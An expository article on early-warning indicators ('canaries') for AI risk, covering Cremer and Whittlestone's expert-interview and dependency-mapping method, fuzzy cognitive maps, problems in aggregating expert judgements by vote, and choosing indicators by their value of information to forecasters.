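# Early-Warning Indicators for AI Risk and Their Effect on Public Debate

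## What early-warning indicators are and why they were proposed for AI

An early-warning indicator for AI risk is an observable development, chosen in advance, that is expected to come before a serious harm or a large social change, early enough to leave time to act. Researchers often call these indicators canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground. An indicator can be a new capability, a research result, or the use of AI in a kind of work it could not do before. The idea's present form comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They set it out in a workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), and expanded on it in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They wanted a method for experts to choose which signs to watch, and in the later paper they argued that citizens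 as well as officials should be able to use them.

### The birds in the mine

Carbon monoxide has no colour, smell or taste, and after a fire or explosion it can linger in a coal mine long enough to kill rescuers. Burrell and Seibert (1916), in *Gases Found in Coal Mines*, a US Bureau of Mines circular for working miners, explained that a man would have trouble detecting 1.5 per cent of the gas with a safety lamp, although that much would overpower him almost at once. How he felt was also a poor guide to the danger. In a Bureau test that the Colliery Guardian (1913) reported, a man left the gas after 20 minutes feeling little discomfort, became very sick an hour later, and needed eight hours to recover.

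According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine*, the British physiologist John Scott Haldane investigated an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in 1896, blamed carbon monoxide, and proposed that miners carry birds or mice. The disaster at the Snaefell mine, where thirty men climbed down ladders into the gas and nineteen died, showed why miners needed a warning. *Progress in State Medicine* records that the younger men, who exerted themselves most trying to get out, fell first, and that the parties who later explored the mine took Haldane's mice and found them very useful. Britain used canaries in its mines until 1986, when it outlawed them in favour of electronic detectors.

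A canary can warn of carbon monoxide because it breathes a lot of air for the amount of blood it has, so it absorbs the gas faster than a man standing next to it and shows symptoms sooner. In *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*, Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930) wrote that the bird's value depends on the margin of time between its visible symptoms and serious poisoning in the man. They described this margin as "not very wide", and the man is absorbing gas throughout it. An occasional bird tolerates more gas than most and shows no symptoms until the man is already in trouble. Birds also tend to sit still in cold air, which makes them less sensitive, and mice huddle in a corner of the cage, where symptoms are hard to see.

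Those complaints are a fair guide to what any warning system needs. There has to be a sign that appears before the hazard does its damage, someone watching for it, and a response that is still possible when it appears. Preferably, people have settled on that response beforehand, as with Burrell and Seibert's instruction to use breathing apparatus wherever the birds showed distress.

The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect than the name "canary" suggests. Carbon monoxide poisons birds and people by the same process, and the Bureau could test this repeatedly. It compared species and recommended canaries because pigeons showed only slight distress after 11 minutes in air with 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide. Nobody can run that experiment for an event that has never happened, so the link between an AI canary and the event it should warn of rests, at first, on experts' judgement about which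 developments lead to which others.

### Terms

The target event is the risk or social change that an indicator is meant to warn of. Cremer and Whittlestone's two examples were the manipulation of voters by algorithms and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI that performs at the level of an average human adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. An indicator's usefulness depends on the target event, so one that helps a labour ministry anticipate changes in clerical jobs may be of no use to an election regulator.

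A milestone is a capability or result that is thought to lie on the way to the target event. Most milestones are not canaries, a word Cremer and Whittlestone reserved for milestones on which many later ones depend. They proposed that experts identify canaries through interviews and a map of the dependencies. Suppose, as in their voter example, that political bots are of little use to a campaign because people stop chatting with them once they notice they are bots. Progress in the relevant language technology would then remove the obstacle. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of attitudes in text, as a possible canary here, but only to illustrate the method, and they had not surveyed anyone who runs such campaigns.

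Lead time is the interval between the indicator's appearance and the target event. In *Artificial Canaries*, a book-chapter reprint of the 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) acknowledge that the scheme assumes such an interval, and that in some cases a canary capability could unlock the next ones very quickly. A false alarm is an indicator that appears but is not followed by the target event.

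A warning shot, unlike an early-warning indicator, is an actual incident of limited harm that people take as evidence that a larger one is possible. An example from another field is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, puts the projected deaths from its radiation at zero. A larger accident followed seven years later, when a reactor at Chernobyl burned. Nobody had chosen Three Mile Island in advance as a sign to watch for, as people do with indicators, which need not involve an accident.

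An indicator also differs from a record of harm already done. A count of manipulated elections, or of jobs lost to automation, may be far more trustworthy than any canary, but it counts people who have already been harmed. (The same count could still be a leading indicator of something worse, if someone had named the worse thing beforehand.) Nor is an indicator a general measure of AI progress. Rising test scores show that AI has become better at those tests, but Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a canary to give a reason to think that a particular, far-reaching effect might be coming. The same score can be an indicator if someone has tied it to a target event beforehand, which matters because almost anything can look like a warning afterwards.

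"Canary strings" are unique codes that researchers insert in test data so they can later check whether a model has trained on it. They are unrelated to the early-warning indicators that are also called canaries.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The case for looking ahead rests on a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. For example, researchers traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when an industry and a way of life had already grown up around the car.

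*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and concludes that the dilemma is real but that societies often get round it. They do best when a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and regulators know what burning fuel gives off. Societies have also done well with civil aviation, where technically competent operators build in several layers of protection without waiting to understand every risk fully. They do badly when the effects depend on how people choose to use the technology, and when one name covers a loose bundle of capabilities. The article lists AI as such a bundle, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Debate about a bundle tends to polarise or turn into arguments over definitions, and rules written around the name cover too much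 or too little. This is a decent argument for seeking signs of one specified event, as Cremer and Whittlestone did, although the article treats AI only in passing.

Collingridge did not rely mainly on better foresight. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, making choices that people can later correct, managing entrenchment, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Canaries address the other half of the problem, the missing knowledge, but do not by themselves keep a technology controllable. Useful lead time therefore ends when people can no longer act on the warning. In a mine, that is when the miner can no longer walk out, which is some time before he dies. For AI, it would be when the companies, customers and governments that depend on a system can no longer easily give it up, which may be well before the target event.

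### Governing in advance, and with whom

Cremer and Whittlestone presented their proposal as anticipatory governance, which means preparing to steer a technology before its effects are settled. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, described it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He was writing about nanotechnology, and the US National Science Foundation had funded a centre at Arizona State University to study its social aspects. Governance in his sense extends well beyond government and includes licences, liability rules, technical standards, codes of conduct, public protest and the decisions scientists make in the laboratory. He wanted to open up options between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it.

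Guston also insisted that anticipation is not prediction. His centre wrote several plausible futures for people to debate and did not try to say which would happen. Canaries fit this approach a little awkwardly, because someone has to choose one event and then look for signs that it is coming. Cremer and Whittlestone recognised this difficulty, at least partly. They rejected watching for supposedly inevitable impacts, and in the 2020 paper they favoured maps of dependencies partly because these help people explore possible futures without committing to one. A short list of signs still has to leave most things out to be useful.

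Anticipatory governance had critics before anyone applied it to AI. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) discusses three of their complaints: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that anticipatory governance made its practitioners complicit in the hubris of the science they studied. A well-chosen indicator would partly answer the complaints about vagueness and public ignorance, since it gives people one definite development to learn about. It does little to answer the complaint about hubris, and Cremer and Whittlestone themselves warned that a good map of the milestones ahead might help researchers reach them faster.

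The public can take part through participatory technology assessment, an organised process in which citizens learn about a technology, deliberate, and advise on how to govern it. Citizens' juries are one form. In spring 2008 Guston's centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum on the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. It was modelled on the Danish consensus conference and held at six places across the United States. Guston concluded that a representative group of lay people can reach discerning judgements about a technology while it is still emerging. He was assessing his own centre's project, and he granted that there were reasonable concerns about the quality of its online sessions and how much it asked of participants. Cremer and Whittlestone caution that some consultations exist to lend legitimacy to a technology that its backers have already decided on, and they do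 not count these as participation.

### What was missing in 2020

By the time Cremer and Whittlestone wrote, researchers had been surveying experts about the future of AI for a decade. In one survey, experts estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, pass third grade, do Nobel-quality work and become superhuman. In others, they estimated when HLMI would arrive. The best known of these surveys defined HLMI as the point when machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding definition than Cremer and Whittlestone's. The answers varied widely. Many questions were ambiguous and the respondents had no training in forecasting, so there was no way to tell whose dates to believe.

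Even with better forecasters, the main problem would have remained. A date for a distant event gives a minister or a voter nothing to look for next year. It also doesn't explain why two experts disagree, or what news would change one of their minds. Someone who expects HLMI in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2100 might be waiting for the same breakthrough or for different ones, and the survey doesn't show which.

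Other groups were measuring AI progress. Stanford's AI Index, for instance, gathered many kinds of indicators into an annual report. These efforts covered the near term well, but Cremer and Whittlestone found no systematic attempt to identify which measures mattered most for anticipating large effects on society.

Cremer and Whittlestone called the shortcomings of the surveys and the trackers complementary. With canaries, they tried to combine the two approaches by starting from a distant event of the kind the surveys asked about and working back to developments of the kind the trackers could follow. They said the idea was inspired by an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had published his own list of canaries earlier in 2020.

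They thought such developments exist because capabilities tend to come in sequence, with some opening the way to many others. They cited the hypothesis that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans. Their examples from AI were multi-layered learning and stochastic gradient descent (the step-by-step method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors), which arguably laid the groundwork for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. These examples make it plausible that key milestones exist, but they were all identified in hindsight, and the fact that the progress was unexpected counts against the idea that experts at the time could have picked them out.

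### Two claims

Cremer and Whittlestone made two claims for canaries, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Early-warning indicators are meant to help governments prepare. Officials have limited time and money, and indicators help them focus both on developments that will soon affect society and that policy can still influence. If limits in sentiment analysis were what held back manipulative bots, a regulator could monitor research on sentiment analysis or restrict access to it. If AI began to make substantial progress on the tasks of one occupation, a government could plan more urgently for unemployment in that occupation. This works only if the indicator is right reasonably often and reaches someone with the power to act.

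The other claim is that early warnings can give the public "time and focus" to influence a technology through democratic means. This claim reflects Cremer and Whittlestone's view that a small group of powerful people largely determined the impacts of AI, that technology firms could bend or avoid policy by lobbying, and that the people who would live with the results knew much less than those who built the systems. Public attention is scarce, and so is money for citizens' assemblies and similar forums. A specific warning sign would give citizens and specialists something to discuss together while they could still make a difference.

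Early-warning indicators give people time if they appear before the event, and focus through the choice of what to watch, which experts make in this scheme. Cremer and Whittlestone conceded that a wrong map could draw undue attention to one avenue of AI progress and distract from more important issues. They thought the risk worth taking because the realistic alternative was no anticipation at all, or the ad hoc guesses of individual scholars. They also noted that their method starts only after someone has chosen the target event, and suggested that the citizens whom a technology affects might help choose it.

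Either claim could be true without the other. A regulator can act on an indicator that no newspaper mentions, and a false alarm can still start a useful public debate. Cremer and Whittlestone tested neither claim. They described the method as a prototype, drew the example map of milestones towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) themselves, and presented the benefits of citizens' assessments as a hypothesis.

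## Choosing indicators by interviewing experts and mapping dependencies

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method with three steps. Experts first name the milestones on the way to the target event. They then draw a causal map, with arrows showing which milestones help bring about which others, and pick out the canaries from it. Cremer and Whittlestone kept the instructions loose because they expected each target event to need its own version of the method.

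### Asking specialists what does not work

The interviewer asks each expert about the limits of current AI that fall within their expertise, then turns the answers into milestones. Machine learning researchers know where current methods fail because they use them every day, and psychologists know which human abilities machines seem to lack. If a researcher says that neural networks need far too many examples, the milestone is learning efficiently from a few. Cremer and Whittlestone advised against asking experts directly what has to happen before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, because no one's training prepares them to answer it.

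For HLMI, they wanted the group to include philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition as well as computer scientists. People who study children and animals have some idea of the order in which mental abilities develop, which is useful because the map has to show an order. Machines may not acquire abilities in a similar order, however. Ideally, a survey of a much larger group would follow the interviews, to check which milestones most experts accept.

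This is a better way of using experts than asking them for dates, but it doesn't remove the original difficulty. In the trial that Cremer and Whittlestone reported, interviewees had to name the biggest limitations of current methods from the perspective of achieving HLMI. They still had to judge which shortcomings matter for HLMI, and nobody specialises in that. The question also directs attention to the defects of existing techniques. A researcher who has just explained what is wrong with a method may not think to add that a much larger version of it might be enough.

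### Drawing the arrows and picking the canaries

An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. A study can give the arrow a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. In the 2020 version of the method, experts split into groups of mixed expertise and each group draws a map. The organisers keep what the maps have in common, and the experts discuss the rest and vote on it. In the 2021 version, each expert can also draw a map alone first, or everyone can draw a single map together.

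In the 2020 paper, canaries were the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. In the 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone added bottlenecks, meaning single milestones that someone must achieve before something important becomes possible.

A small invented map with six milestones and a target event, T, shows why the addition matters. Arrows run from A to B, C and D; from G to D; from B, C and D to E; and from E to T. Incoming arrows are alternatives, so any one of B, C or D makes E possible, and either A or G makes D possible.

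| Milestone | Outgoing arrows | Arrows left to cross before T | Can T happen without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 | Yes, through G and D |
| G | 1 | 3 | Yes, through A |
| B, C, D | 1 each | 2 | Yes, through either of the others |
| E | 1 | 1 | No |

A has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the canary under the 2020 rule. It gives an early warning, three steps before T, and opens three routes at once. But T can also arrive without A, if researchers go through G and D, so anyone watching only A could miss it. E has a single outgoing arrow, so counting arrows would not select it, yet every route to T runs through it. E gives a more specific warning than A because it leads only to T, but the warning comes later, with one step remaining. A suits somebody who needs years to prepare, while E suits a regulator who can act quickly and for whom acting on a false alarm would be very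 damaging.

All of this depends on the map being complete. If the experts have overlooked a direct route from C to T, E is no longer a bottleneck, and its absence no longer means that T is some way off. It also depends on what the arrows mean. If they are requirements instead of alternatives, so that E needs B, C and D together and D needs both A and G, then all six milestones are bottlenecks for T. The minimum definition of an arrow allows both readings, so a panel would have to agree on one before drawing the map.

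Another weakness of counting arrows is that the count depends on how finely people divide the later milestones. If someone splits B into two, A then has four outgoing arrows and looks more important, although nothing in the world has changed.

### Putting numbers on the map

In the 2020 paper Cremer and Whittlestone recommended a kind of causal map that can carry numbers, the fuzzy cognitive map, which the engineer Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. Each milestone has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives the example of an arrow of weight 0.5 from stress to depression: the positive sign means that more stress causes more depression. A computer then updates all the values together, one step at a time, by the rule

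xⱼ(t+1) = f( xⱼ(t) + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) )

where xⱼ(t) is the value of milestone j at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the arrow from i to j, and f is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In words, each milestone keeps the value it has and gains a contribution from every milestone that points to it, in proportion to how far along that milestone is and how strong the arrow is. *FCMpy* (2021), which documents a software package for these maps, lists this rule alongside one that leaves out the milestone's own current value. Keeping the current value makes sense here, because a capability doesn't usually disappear once someone has built it.

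In this example, every arrow in the small map has a weight of 0.5, and f caps values at 1. A starts at 1 and everything else, including G, starts at 0. After one step, B, C and D are at 0.5. After two steps, they have reached 1 and E is at 0.75. T first rises at the third step, to 0.375, and reaches 1 at the fifth.

Smaller weights would slow this down, but T would still reach 1, because no value can fall when all the arrows are positive and f only cuts off the excess. Cremer and Whittlestone used only positive arrows because they wanted to show how capabilities enable one another. In a simulation like this on their map, HLMI would therefore arrive eventually, whatever the weights. The simulation could suggest an order of events, but its steps don't correspond to years or any other unit of time. The smoother sigmoid function that *FCMpy* offers, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), has a different problem.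 It equals one half when x is zero, so a milestone that nobody has worked on and that no arrow leads to would be half achieved after a single step.

In the end they set no weights, because their interviewees had described limitations in such general terms that numbers would have meant little. In the later paper, Cremer and Whittlestone warned that figures on very broad questions might give a false sense of certainty, though they thought numbers could be useful in narrower fields with more evidence. Even without weights, these maps bring people's unstated assumptions into the open, where others can argue with them. Jetter and Kok (2014) also claim this benefit in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*.

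### The trial with 25 interviews

The trial drew on interviews with 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks end to end. Nine worked in machine learning and five in computer science with a specialisation in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. They came from universities and companies and were at different career stages. The opening questions included what deep learning would never be able to do and whether the interviewee saw limitations that others seemed not to notice.

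The 2020 paper lists 34 milestones drawn from the answers. Some are fairly concrete, such as grammar, answering open-ended questions about a picture, and learning from small amounts of data. Others are very broad, including common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception, which the list defines as the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective.

Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map of dependencies themselves. They supposed, for example, that a system has to handle abstract concepts before it can account for things it can't observe, and has to account for those things before it can reason well about causes. They called the result one of many possible maps and cited an earlier survey in which experts had found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. The interviewees supplied the milestones but didn't help map the dependencies, so the trial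 tested the first step of the method and only illustrated the other two.

Two milestones on the 2020 map had clearly more outgoing arrows than the rest. One was symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into abstract, separate parts that a system can label and recombine. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this ability underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The other was flexible memory itself, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, update and use for new tasks.

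They explained the arrows around flexible memory one by one. A single arrow leads in, from representations, because storing raw, detailed input would take up too much room and memory needs something more compact. Five arrows lead out:

- to reinterpretation, since a system must retrieve old data before it can revise its view of them
- to learning from changing data
- to continual learning, which like learning from changing data requires a system to modify what it has already stored
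- to acting in "brittle" environments, where rewards come long after the actions that earned them and the system has to remember what it did
- to analogical reasoning, which compares a new case with stored ones

Each step is reasonable on its own, but no experiment supports any of them. The steps are arguments from what the words mean and from how a designer might build such a system.

In 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone named a third candidate canary, positing unobservables, which is the ability to recognise and use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or someone's intentions. They relied on the same 25 interviews, so the new candidate must have come from changes in their own map or in how many arrows they thought a canary needed. They added it within a few months and without new evidence from experts, which shows how much the choice of canaries depends on the researchers'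 own judgment.

### What the experts disagreed about

Cremer published the interviews separately in *Deep limitations?* (2021), where the number of limitations is 40. She wasn't trying to settle who was right. She wanted the reasons behind the disagreement, and she traced it to five open questions:

- whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively
- whether their ability to generalise beyond their training examples is grounds for optimism
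- whether they can build compact models that explain causes, and whether they need to
- whether long-term planning will emerge by itself if the training environment is complex enough
- whether a system must learn by intervening in a complex, real environment

All the interviewees thought deep learning useful. The optimists were impressed by how much had come from adding data and computing power, and thought new skills, such as reasoning, might emerge from adding more. One expected HLMI to take some ingenuity, ordinary progress and a great deal more computing power. The pessimists, often drawing on what they knew about animal intelligence, thought essential insights were missing. They also suspected that the easy successes were nearly used up. One compared the expectation of continued progress to religious faith.

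Pessimists and optimists interpreted the same list of limitations differently. Pessimists who pointed to grammar, or to the lack of separable representations, saw this as a sign that deep learning needed a new idea. Optimists might agree that an ability was missing but think that larger models would acquire it, or that intelligence didn't require it. This disagreement is the interviews' most important finding, but turning limitations into milestones hides it, because the map doesn't distinguish obstacles that need a breakthrough from those that a bigger computer will overcome.

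For anyone choosing indicators the difference is large. If the pessimists were right, abilities would arrive one after another as researchers solved distinct problems, and a map of dependencies would be a sensible guide to what to watch. If the optimists were right, many abilities might arrive more or less together as models grew, as grammar and reading comprehension did within about three years, and the amount of computing used in training might have been the better thing to watch. It isn't among the milestones, because the interviews asked what was wrong with deep learning and a shortage of computing power is an odd answer to that question. (Scalability is on the list, but it means learning to handle new features without needing disproportionately more data and computing, which is close to the opposite idea.)

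### Applying the method to voter manipulation

The other illustration in the 2021 paper starts from a social harm, the manipulation of elections by algorithms, and divides the experts' work in two. To find out what holds back online manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed interviewing the people who do it: managers of online political campaigns, foreign consulting firms that specialise in swaying opinion on social media, and government bodies that run fake accounts. For the sake of the example, they assumed that the main obstacle was that social bots were poor at conversation.

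A different group would then work out how to remove that obstacle. Machine learning researchers who specialise in language would know the technical barriers. Developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would know which linguistic skills usually come first and could suggest tests for them. Because the question crosses so many fields, the whole group would draw a single map in a workshop. A mediator would stop people from making judgements outside their own subject, and a majority vote would settle disagreements. The canaries would be the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that must be reached before a series of later ones.

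The method fits this case better than it fits HLMI. Somebody has met the obstacle in practice, and the target event is narrower, which by the two researchers' own account makes it easier to reduce the uncertainty in a map. But a firm that runs fake accounts has little reason to tell academics which advance would help it most, when the purpose of the study is to let regulators act before the firm does. The canary could also appear without the harm, because better bots would make manipulation cheaper but might still not change voters' minds. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that researchers disputed how much effect algorithmic campaigns had had on elections up to then.

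### Who takes part, and what they mean

Since every step relies on judgement, a different set of experts could produce a different map. More than half of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning or computer science, and the published breakdown includes no evolutionary biologists, although Cremer and Whittlestone recommended including them. *Deep limitations?* reports that Cremer preferred experts who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of HLMI, that most were in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that 23 of the 25 were white men. The sample is defensible for Cremer's purpose, which was to gather a variety of arguments rather than conduct a representative poll, but it is a weaker basis for deciding which milestones a government should watch.

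Cremer and Whittlestone warned that machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work in, and that people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. They recommended deciding in advance which kinds of expertise the question needs and mixing them, arguing that diverse groups tend to judge better. They conceded that a large and varied group would find it harder to agree on one map, and that organisers would be tempted to invite a smaller group of like-minded people.

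Finding suitable experts is hard in any case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about the technical side of estimating AI risks, lists as obstacles a scarcity of experts, a lack of people who know both a risk domain and AI development, and the cost of questioning them properly. Participants wanted to know whether language models could stand in for human experts, though some were uneasy about how little evidence there was that this works. Using language models to choose canaries would be odd, because AI systems would be supplying the judgements about which signs of dangerous AI to look for.

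Vague milestones are at least as serious a problem. The researchers kept each interviewee's own terms to avoid distorting anyone's view, so some entries on the list overlap. Representation, variable binding and disentanglement are separate items on the list but share one node on the map. That node presumably gathered the outgoing arrows of all three, which made it more likely to become a candidate. The definition of flexible memory also came without a test for whether a system has it, so two people could look at the same system in the same year and disagree about whether it had reached the milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone knew that naming the canaries was not enough, and the follow-up work they proposed included creating metrics and benchmarks for them.

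To deal with uncertainty in general, they expected to revise the map as poorly understood milestones turned out to consist of several smaller ones and new arrows appeared, which could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. They suggested marking the doubtful parts of the map and, at the last step, setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, accepting some false alarms. Revising the map is scientifically sensible, but it makes the indicators harder to judge. If experts can redraw the map after each surprise, nobody will be able to tell how often the canaries gave correct warnings unless someone keeps the old versions.

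### What a vote does to a map

When experts can't agree on an arrow, Cremer and Whittlestone resort to voting. A vote of 13 to 12 puts the same arrow on the map as a vote of 25 to 0, so readers of the finished map can't tell a consensus from a near-even split. Marking uncertain arrows, as Cremer and Whittlestone suggested, would solve this. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, found a deeper problem. Votes on single arrows can produce a map that no voter believes.

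Their example is an aid agency that consults three experts on famine. The first thinks that poor crops lead to famine and famine to political conflict. The second thinks that famine leads to conflict and conflict to poor crops. The third thinks that conflict leads to poor crops and poor crops to famine. Each view is coherent and has a beginning and an end. But if the group decides each causal link by majority vote, all three links pass by two votes to one. The group then adopts a circle that no member proposed, in which poor crops lead to famine, famine to conflict, and conflict back to poor crops.

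The problem extends beyond majority voting. Bradley and colleagues proved that with three or more items on the map, no procedure can meet four modest conditions together. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any combination of loop-free maps from the experts, always returns a loop-free map, decides each arrow only by the opinions on that arrow with no bias for or against including it, and does not copy the same expert's map every time.

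A higher threshold for accepting an arrow prevents loops only if it is very high. With m items and n experts, an arrow needs more than (m − 1)/m × n votes. For a map with all 34 milestones from the 2020 list and a panel of 25, that is more than 24.26 votes, so every expert would have to agree. If the panel disagrees much, requiring unanimity may leave hardly any arrows. Even when all the experts think that one milestone leads to another, the map can omit the connection, because if each expert has a different intermediate step in mind, no single arrow gets enough votes.

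Experts can avoid loops by agreeing beforehand on the order in which the milestones will arrive, but for AI that order is much of what they are trying to find out. The panel can also vote on the arrows one at a time and rule out any that would close a loop. The result may then depend on the order of the votes, and a chair who prefers a particular canary could arrange the agenda to favour it.

Loops are less of a problem in fuzzy cognitive maps, which allow feedback, and some feedback between milestones is plausible. Better memory might help a system draw analogies, and better analogies might help it organise its memory. But an early-warning indicator has to come before the development it warns of, and the milestones in a loop have no first step.

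A later paper, *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026), combines experts' maps without a vote, taking a weighted average for each arrow. If 13 of 25 equally weighted experts draw an arrow at full strength and the others leave it out, the combined arrow has a weight of 0.52. That weight reflects the split, but it would be the same if all 25 experts had set the weight at 0.52. An expert who never thought of a milestone also counts as having given all its arrows a weight of zero.

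Their method then adjusts the weights for each question, giving more weight to experts whose maps lead to predictions far from those of the combined map, on the principle that evidence is relevant if it would change the conclusion. This keeps dissenting views from being averaged away, but it would also protect unfounded ones, because the calculation assumes that all the experts are equally credible. Adigun and colleagues tried the method on seven artificial experts, made by randomly altering a published map of the causes of stroke, so it is still untested on real people who disagree about AI.

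### A map of milestones as a research plan

A list of AI's limitations that shows which to overcome first is also a plan for overcoming them. Cremer and Whittlestone raised this worry in both papers and wrote that the process would probably highlight important research projects and improve the field's road map. Their own material supports this worry. In *Deep limitations?* Cremer used the 25 interviews to propose a research agenda for overcoming the limitations, including experiments, benchmarks and competitions, and she recommended using expert disagreement to guide progress in AI.

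They replied that the danger has to be weighed against the benefit of being able to debate and shape the effects of AI in advance, which they expected to be greater. They also said that people who identify a canary should consider the risks of progress on it and explain those risks to the researchers who might pursue it. Neither reply gives a way to decide when a map is too dangerous to publish.

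A remark that Cremer and Whittlestone made for another purpose supports a better defence. They observed that researchers already have rough maps of this kind in their heads and bet on them whenever they choose one project over another. If so, researchers would learn less from a published map than officials and citizens, who have no such map. The argument works best for a map that only records what the field already believes. It is weaker for the map that Cremer and Whittlestone hoped for, in which a varied group combines its knowledge and does better than any one expert, because researchers would learn from that map too. The map they published was the work of two people and contained no technical detail, and it is hard to believe that it sped anything up.

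### Later panels

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the method's accuracy can only be learned by trying it and comparing its predictions with what happens. In 2020 they had described their demonstration as the basis for a full study with a broader range of experts. No such study seems to have appeared, and there is no sign that another group has taken a panel through all three steps.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that it is possible to assemble a large expert panel. It is a Delphi study with 272 participants from around the world. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers in light of the group's. The study concerns which risks deserve priority, which could help someone choose a target event. But a ranking of risks does not show what each risk depends on, so a government that accepted the ranking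 would still need to find out what to watch for.

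## Choosing indicators by how much they would change forecasts

A second way to choose indicators is by how much each would change the forecast of a target event. A causal map does not provide this information, because it shows only which milestones lead to which others. Forecasters estimate how likely the target event is now, how likely a particular sign is to appear by a given date, and how likely the event would be if the sign does or does not appear. The organisers keep the signs that would change the forecast most, on average.

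### What a sign is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives the target event a probability of 10 per cent. She thinks a certain sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing by 2030, and that her estimate will rise to 30 per cent if it does. Her estimate if it doesn't appear is then no longer a free choice, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

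0.10 = (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × x)

This gives x = 0.05, so her estimate must fall to 5 per cent if 2030 passes without the sign. She has a 20 per cent chance of moving up by 20 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of moving down by 5, so the average shift is 8 points. For any sign, half of the average shift comes from the possibility that it does not appear.

An indicator that is almost certain to appear is of little use to a forecaster. Suppose she puts the chance of an event at 10 per cent and the chance of the indicator appearing at 95 per cent, and the event can't happen without the indicator. If the indicator appears, her estimate rises only to about 10.5 per cent, because she already expected to see it. If it doesn't appear, she can rule the event out, but there is only a 5 per cent chance of that. On average, her estimate would move by 1 percentage point.

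Very unlikely signs also score badly. If a sign would raise the estimate from 10 to 90 per cent but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, the average shift is 0.16 percentage points. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call such signs "red flags" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and concentrate on signs with larger expected effects. That makes sense when deciding which questions deserve a forecaster's time, but a low score is a poor reason to stop watching for a red flag, especially if watching takes little effort.

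Percentage points are also awkward when some people start from 25 per cent and others from 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the main studies of this method for AI, therefore measures the uncertainty that a sign would remove. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at one half. The value of information is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Dividing by the uncertainty before gives a percentage, where 100 per cent would be as good as learning whether the target event happens. In the first example, uncertainty falls from 0.469 to an average of 0.405, so the sign removes about 14 per cent of it. The near-certain sign removes less than 2 per cent.

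### From interviews to questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records). In about an hour, each interviewee described events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would change their estimate of the risk, usually at three successive dates. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

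Its staff then wrote 75 questions with rules for settling them. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of "control of their own destiny", for instance through a blacklist. The resulting question lists several ways this could happen by 2030. For example, AI systems in some country could keep at least 1 per cent of the population from their money for a year, or stop 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

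Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question to help produce a shortlist, then around 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

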